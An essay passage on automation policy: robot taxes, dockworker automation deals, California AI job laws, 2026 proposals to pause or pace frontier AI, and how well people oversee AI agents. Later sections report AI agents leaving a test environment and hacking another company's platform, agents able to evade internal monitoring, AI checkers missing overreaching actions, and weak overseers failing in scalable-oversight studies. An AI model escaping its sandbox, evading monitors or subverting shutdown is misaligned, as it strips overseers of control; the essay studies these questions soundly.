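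If automation mainly leads firms to hire fewer beginners, many of the people who lose out never had the job. Severance pay, retraining for dismissed staff and rules on dismissal will not help them.

### Which taxes slow automation

A government can slow automation without opposing it by putting a small tax on each automated task or machine. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) sets out a model in which firms automate too much, and shows that a tax on profits does nothing to stop them. A firm that earns the most by automating 60% of its tasks also keeps the most after tax at 60%, whether the government takes a tenth of its profit or half. A basic income paid to everyone leaves the firm's choice unchanged for much the same reason. Either policy could still support people who lose their jobs, but only a charge on each automated task or machine changes how much firms automate.

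The best-known estimate of the right charge comes from Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They assume that the government can tax income but has to apply the same schedule to everyone, so it cannot give a special tax cut to welders whom robots have replaced. More robots widen the gaps between high and low pay. To leave everyone as well off as before, the government has to redistribute more through income tax, which leads people to work less and costs it revenue. The robot tax charges the buyers of robots for that lost revenue. Slightly simplified, the formula adds up the following product over every level of pay:

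t = sum of τ × (x / R) × εH / (1 + εM) × g

In this formula, t is the tax as a share of a robot's price, τ is the marginal income tax rate at that level of pay, x is what people at that level earn, and R is total spending on robots. The two ε terms measure how strongly people change their hours when their pay changes. εM includes the effect of being richer or poorer, and εH leaves it out. g is the percentage by which the pay gap at that level widens when the number of robots rises by 1%.

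The estimated taxes are all small. Costinot and Werning took g from a study of industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. With both ε terms at 0.5, they got a tax of 4.28%. Setting εM to zero raises the fraction in the formula from one third to one half, and the tax to 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT news article on the published version of their paper, gives a lower range of 1% to 3.7%.

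The tax is small largely because of the model's assumptions. The formula counts only changes in relative pay, so if robots cut everybody's wages by a tenth, it would give a tax of zero. Nobody in the model spends a year out of work. The estimate also assumes that the government adjusts income tax. If income tax were stuck at 27%, a government that cared only about the poorest would want a robot tax of more than 125%, and one indifferent to inequality would want to subsidise robots by 11%. Even then, Costinot and Werning found that reforming income tax would do far more good than taxing robots.

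They also found that the best tax can fall as robots spread, because each extra robot then does less to widen pay gaps. More automation therefore doesn't always justify a higher tax. But their evidence comes from a time when American firms had about one robot for every thousand workers, so it is a weak guide to software that can do part of almost every office job.

### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a different reason for slowing automation, which applies even if the government does not care about inequality. The argument starts from the facts that displaced workers take a long time to find a new occupation and that banks rarely lend to people between jobs.

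Suppose a firm can borrow at 5%, so it treats $1,000 today as worth $1,050 next year. A worker who has just lost her job expects to earn more later, but her rent is due now, and she would give up $1,300 next year for $1,000 today. When the firm decides how fast to automate, it uses its own rate and ignores hers. It therefore automates too fast, taking income from workers when they need it most. If it automated a little more slowly, displaced workers could gain more than everyone else lost.

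In their model of the American economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years and falls to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, half of the transition takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

The average gain is 0.20%, down from 4% in a 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi. Because the estimate fell so much between drafts, it is better evidence for the direction of the policy than for how much good it would do.

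The case for the tax also depends on the government being unable to lend or give displaced workers enough money at the right time. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of the tax would take about $20,000 per displaced worker, and that the total would far exceed what the United States has budgeted for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. Slowing automation costs the treasury less, but it lowers the incomes of other workers and later generations.

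Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, also favour a temporary tax. In their model, workers already in routine occupations cannot switch, but young people can choose a different occupation. The best policy is to tax robots until the last of the existing routine workers retires. This assumes that young people can tell which occupations are safe. The AI evidence makes that doubtful, because young people who trained for programming then found fewer jobs in it.

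None of these estimates accounts for Ricardo's worry that owners would move their capital abroad. A 5% tax probably would not drive much capital away, but a 125% tax might. Governments would also have to decide what counts as taxable automation, which is easy to do with a robot arm but hard with an update to office software. A simpler first step would be to stop subsidising machines. Beraja and Zorzi point out that the American tax system favours automation, and that South Korea has reduced its tax credits for it.

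### Two dock agreements

Unions have sometimes negotiated terms for accepting automation. In 1960 the union of West Coast dockworkers agreed to let employers bring in machinery and drop old work rules, including some that made crews handle the same cargo twice. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years. The money funded early retirement and guaranteed fully registered dockworkers a minimum income if machines left them short of work. The employers also promised not to lay these workers off.

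The deal worked well at first, partly because cargo happened to grow so quickly in the 1960s that the employers never had to pay the income guarantee. But the deal did not cover workers with a lower grade of registration, and it gave the union less say over the shipping containers that soon transformed the trade. In 1971 the union went on strike, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers, and stayed out for more than four months in all. The West Coast now has the only fully autonomous cranes in American ports.

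Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts took a harder line, closing container shipping on both coasts with a three-day strike in October 2024. They then won a contract that runs until 30 September 2030, raises wages by 62% and bars equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". The two sides have to agree on any new technology or go to arbitration. Employers also have to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025), the dockworkers' union, called this "full protection against automation".

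That is an exaggeration. Employers can keep buying semi-automated cranes and assigning several to one operator, as they do in Bayonne. Labor Notes calculates that even with the extra job, each crane will need less labour than a traditional one. In New Jersey the new workers will maintain the equipment instead of operating it, so the clause puts no one else in control of a lift and is hard to justify on safety grounds.

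The clause is a rather clever answer to lost work, though, because it acts as a charge on each machine. If the extra worker costs $150,000 a year, an employer will buy the crane only if it saves more than that. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes and would have to create 36 jobs. This kind of charge changes a firm's decision, and the money goes to dockworkers instead of the treasury.

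The 1960 agreement gave particular workers security and allowed the machines. The current agreement keeps out the most advanced machines and protects a number of jobs, at least until 2030. It probably costs the public more, because shipping companies can pass on the higher wages and ports cannot use equipment that might lower their costs. Both agreements were possible because dockworkers can stop a country's trade within hours. Call centre workers have no such power, and their employer can move the work abroad if they strike.

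### Reserving posts by law

Workers without that power can ask legislators to protect their jobs. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. One bars administrators from replacing faculty at California State University with AI, and the other requires public school employees and contractors to be human. Merchant supports the laws and presents them as protection for workers.

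Requiring a person may also benefit the public, depending on the function. A classroom aide who looks after six-year-olds can notice that a child is ill or has been hurt at home, and can answer to the parents for what she did about it. These are good reasons to keep a person there, whatever happens to employment. Schools also employ payroll clerks and cafeteria cashiers, but few parents have a stake in whether a person or a machine does those jobs. A rule that covers all staff specifies jobs rather than functions, much like the old laws that kept firemen on diesel locomotives.

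University teaching is harder to judge. A failing grade can keep a student out of a career, and she can reasonably want a person to explain it. Students may also work harder for a lecturer who knows them. But a university could meet both needs and still use software for some lessons, as long as lecturers set the grades and saw students regularly. A law that kept lecturers even where students learned just as much from software would be protecting the lecturers' jobs. That can be a legitimate aim, but students and taxpayers should know that they are paying for it.

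These rules may also protect fewer jobs than they seem to. Requiring every employee to be human does not stop a school district from employing fewer people. A district could buy software that does the work of ten clerks, keep one clerk, and still comply.

California chose a more transparent method for journalism. A law that Newsom signed at about the same time gives local news outlets a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. A publisher can still replace reporters with AI but loses the credit for each one it lays off. The state can compare the policy's cost with the number of reporters it keeps employed, whereas the cost of reserving a post for a person is hidden in the budget of a school or university.

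Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. The bill would have given workers time to negotiate terms, as the dockworkers did in 1960, but it would not have saved any particular job. The dockworkers' income guarantee covered people already working on the docks, so it would have ended when they retired. A job reserved by law has no such end date, and it may next go to someone who could easily have trained for something else.

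## Applying the distinction to general-purpose AI

California could write rules for teaching and dismissal because legislators could name each function. General-purpose AI is harder to cover this way because one model can draft a school's letters, write a hospital's staff schedule and look for weaknesses in a bank's computers. Its users also keep finding new uses for it.

Any list of functions therefore goes out of date. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, listed risky uses but had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on such models before adopting the Act in 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.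 He points out that in only four years, AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at such companies.

The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what people use it for. A company that makes cameras for delivery vans knows that its customers will use them to judge drivers. The maker of a chatbot doesn't know when a hospital manager pastes in a year of staff records and asks which two nurses to dismiss. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider. This puts the duties on an organisation that knows how the system is used, but the hospital cannot see how the developer trained the model.

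The overseer may also understand too little to check the system's work. A nurse can check a pump by recalculating the drip rate, but an engineer who has to approve 2,000 lines of code that a model wrote in ten minutes may need days to understand them. If the model is a better programmer than she is, she may miss a flaw no matter how long she looks.

### Proposals to stop or slow AI

In 2026, politicians, campaigners and AI companies proposed very different restrictions on the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models. The table lists these proposals roughly from broadest to narrowest.

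| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium bill, March | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A later law that expressly lifts it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Superintelligence, systems with "precursor" traits and, for a time, advanced AI development | Safety rules would end the pause; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
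| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November | Models more capable than today's, and AI research run by AI | A court would decide |
| Amodei's plan, November | Using a new model for AI research in its first 60 to 90 days | The end of the waiting period |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing yet; the signers want tools for slowing AI | Does not apply |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November | No class of AI; they want stronger institutions | Does not apply |

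The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) comes closest to opposing AI in general, because it would stop construction of data centres whether they were meant to forecast hurricanes or train chatbots. But construction could resume once Congress passed comprehensive safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the bill, was bargaining over terms, a little like the knitters of Arnold who disabled frames without wrecking them.

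*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill with Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that companies would need federal approval before deploying other advanced systems, and that some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

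As with autonomous weapons, banning one class of system need not mean opposing technology. A legislator could ban superintelligence while welcoming AI that reads mammograms. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as drawing a line at one type of AI. That line may be in the wrong place, though, because current models already match people at many tasks, so a ban on systems that "match" people could outlaw products that millions use. Cappelletti describes the threshold as exceeding human ability, which would cover fewer systems.

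The ban is also permanent, which the sponsors' reasons don't quite justify. Sanders told Cappelletti that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control". That objection would no longer apply if somebody proved that people could control one. A 2025 statement is more consistent. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. As quoted in an earlier draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026), it calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, along with strong public support. The safety condition works much like an equivalence test.

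EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which four nonprofits ask a court to bar five AI developers from building anything more capable than their best systems as of 12 November. The nonprofits also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The first request is a freeze that would apply regardless of a model's purpose, so it might block a model that was better at translation and no better at hacking. The second restricts only one function, AI research, and would still let people do that research with AI's help.

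Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) left their test environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took days to notice. They argue that the developers don't fully understand their systems and can't reliably control them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling by the day after the filing.

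At least one plaintiff, the consumer group Public Citizen, is not opposed to all AI. It has published a model state law on the use of AI in decisions about health insurance coverage, which would be pointless if the group wanted insurers to use no AI at all.

### A speed limit for AI research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the aim is to give risk prevention time to keep up.

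The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better one with little human help. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself. During those 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later models. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

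Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the capabilities he fears, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

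The effect of the wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. If a lab must wait w days before using a new model for research, and then needs d days to build the next one, it can produce 365 / (w + d) generations a year. With d at 120 days, a 14-day wait lowers the pace only from 3.0 to 2.7. If AI cut d to ten days, the same wait would lower it from 36.5 to about 15, and a 90-day wait would lower it to below four. The limit matters most in the situation Häggström fears, but 15 generations a year would still be alarmingly fast. The lab could also keep using its previous model during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest.

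Amodei's plan raises the question of who should control adoption. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. An agreement among companies may also be illegal. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down. Both objections are reasons to let governments decide, as Amodei's proposed legislation would partly do.

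Employees of the leading companies had asked for government help in July. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the option of a pause, described as "the option to buy time" in the passage Reece (2026) quotes. They did not ask for a pause itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

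They thought governments had to be involved because no company can slow down alone without falling behind, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can slow down a little, but one that stopped for a year would probably lose its customers to a competitor that kept going.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan rely least on controlling development. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Of the six positions, theirs is closest to controlling functions.

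### Where the list of precursor traits leads

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is broader than its name suggests. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

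Some ordinary software speeds up AI research. For years, engineers have used programs that try thousands of settings for a neural network and keep the best, which researchers used to do by hand. Free code libraries that calculate how to adjust a network have sped up research enormously. Whether the Act would cover such tools depends on what a court counts as AI and how it reads "greatly". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. A court could reasonably decide either way whether that counts as "greatly".

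Another listed trait is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Security firms sell programs that do this to help banks find their own weak points. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. If a court counted an infusion pump's software as AI, a literal reading of this ban might cover a pump that keeps running after someone presses "off" until a nurse confirms that the drug should stop.

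General-purpose models are a bigger problem for the drafters, because the Act refers to what a system can do, not to how people use it. A hospital that used a model only to write letters would still possess a system capable of AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the Act would ban current products.

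They could narrow it by applying the traits only to systems above a stated level of general ability, or by prohibiting automated AI research instead of the capacity for it. Casar seems to be moving toward the second option. According to Reason, he said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

### Who is a Luddite now

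People who oppose such restrictions often use "Luddite" as an insult. Free Republic, a conservative American forum, has a copy of Dahlkamp and Brugger's 2026 Politico report, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, tagged "ludditedemagogues". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 "Luddite Award" to people warning of an AI catastrophe, including Elon Musk.

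Others accept the name "Luddite". Mueller and Merchant use it with pride for people who resist the terms on which employers introduce technology, and a group of New York teenagers who gave up their smartphones called themselves the Luddite Club. By contrast, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models, describes most of its members as techno-optimists.

The comparison fits the argument about jobs fairly well. Dahlkamp and Brugger note that Sanders and Casar have warned of mass job losses, and quote Casar as saying that AI is making millions of Americans "poorer, less safe and less free". The first complaint is similar to the croppers'. Both groups also asked a legislature to take the decision away from the machines' owners.

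The Luddite comparison fits the argument about safety badly. The croppers feared a machine that worked, while the nonprofits fear machines that don't do what their makers intend and that nobody can reliably control. Public Citizen's head of federal AI policy blames companies for deploying agents "without adequate safeguards", an objection that good safeguards would answer. Many of today's critics also build the technology, whereas mill owners did not join the Luddites. And since the original Luddites accepted most machines, accurately comparing someone to them would not imply that the person opposes technology in general.

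Judging by polls, most of the public doesn't oppose AI in general either. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Wanting slower development doesn't mean wanting no AI. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but someone can share that concern and use a chatbot every day. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in each. These polls are better evidence that people want AI to slow down than that they reject it, though none shows which functions people would keep for themselves.

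### How closely people check AI agents

A rule that a person must approve an agent's actions depends on her looking at them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their attention or may mean that they miss more.

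Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of its agent's requests for permission, but an agreement rate alone does not prove carelessness. A survey of about 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, is more worrying. About 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

Anthropic responded by letting a second AI system judge many of the requests. In the company's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. Nobody can tell whether it is better than human reviewers without the same two rates for them. METR reported in October 2026 that agents at OpenAI could have avoided the company's internal monitoring in several ways.

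These figures are also from coding, where people can often test whether the work is right. Someone who approves an agent's legal strategy or hiring plan may have to wait years to find out.

### Whether controlling functions is enough

Supporters of human control over high-stakes functions reason that an AI system needs access as well as ability to do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people decide how much access to give a system, and that organisations are slow to hand over functions where errors have serious consequences. A hospital, for example, can let a model read prescriptions without letting it change them. It can also keep logs, run audits and install automatic cut-outs, so that safety does not depend on one reviewer staying alert. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan add that AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on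 open-ended ones, which suggests that people will still be needed for many decisions.

Strong institutions also protect against models outside the law's reach. A bank that repairs its software is safer from every attacker, including one using a stolen or foreign model. A ban in one country doesn't protect the bank from those models. Ricardo saw a similar problem with discouraging machinery in one country, which he thought would drive capital to others. The bill described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, addresses the limits of a national ban by directing the United States to seek international agreements.

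The opposing argument is that all these safeguards rely on somebody noticing when the system does something wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side oversees the other. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, where a gap that size gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. The estimates were 52% for a debating game and between 9% and 14% for the other three. Games are only a rough guide to hospitals and banks, but the results suggest that oversight can fail badly when the overseer is much weaker.

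People supervise experts who know more than they do. A hospital board can oversee surgeons even if its members can't perform surgery. But it relies on other surgeons to judge the work, and a surgeon performs only a few operations a day, few enough for others to review. If only another AI can judge an AI's work, the board has to trust the second system, which may share the first one's faults.

The July incident is a problem for a policy based on functions because the agents were still in a test environment. No hospital or bank had yet decided what to let them do, so a list of permitted uses would not have covered them. Defenders of that policy can reply that this was a failure of ordinary security, and that a properly isolated test would have prevented it. That may be true, but OpenAI would have had to isolate the test during development. In practice, governments can intervene before a model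 is in general use. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one model after officials examined its capabilities.

Whether that is necessary depends partly on whether a mistake can be undone. If a failing AI system disrupts a bank for a week, institutions can learn from the failure, as aviation has learned from crashes. If a failure could cause a permanent loss of control, they might have no chance to correct it, and it would be reasonable to demand proof of safety before anyone builds the system. Kapoor and his colleagues take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. The plaintiffs think the risk is already too high to accept.

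Controlling the development of AI would not replace human control of specific functions. A ban on superintelligence would not help a van driver whom a camera has scored unfairly, and she would still have a claim to an answer from a person even if nobody ever built a more capable model. A rule on dismissals, in turn, would do little for someone who fears losing control of AI altogether.

The two policies overlap in AI research, because it is both a function that people can keep for themselves and the way developers make more capable systems. The lawsuit's second request, Casar's skinny bill and Amodei's waiting period would all restrict AI's role in it. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and a researcher who signs off on experiments that a model has designed, run and summarised may have only nominal control. A waiting period would give her time, but she would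 also need evidence from outside the model, the authority to stop the work, and protection if stopping it made her employer lose its lead.
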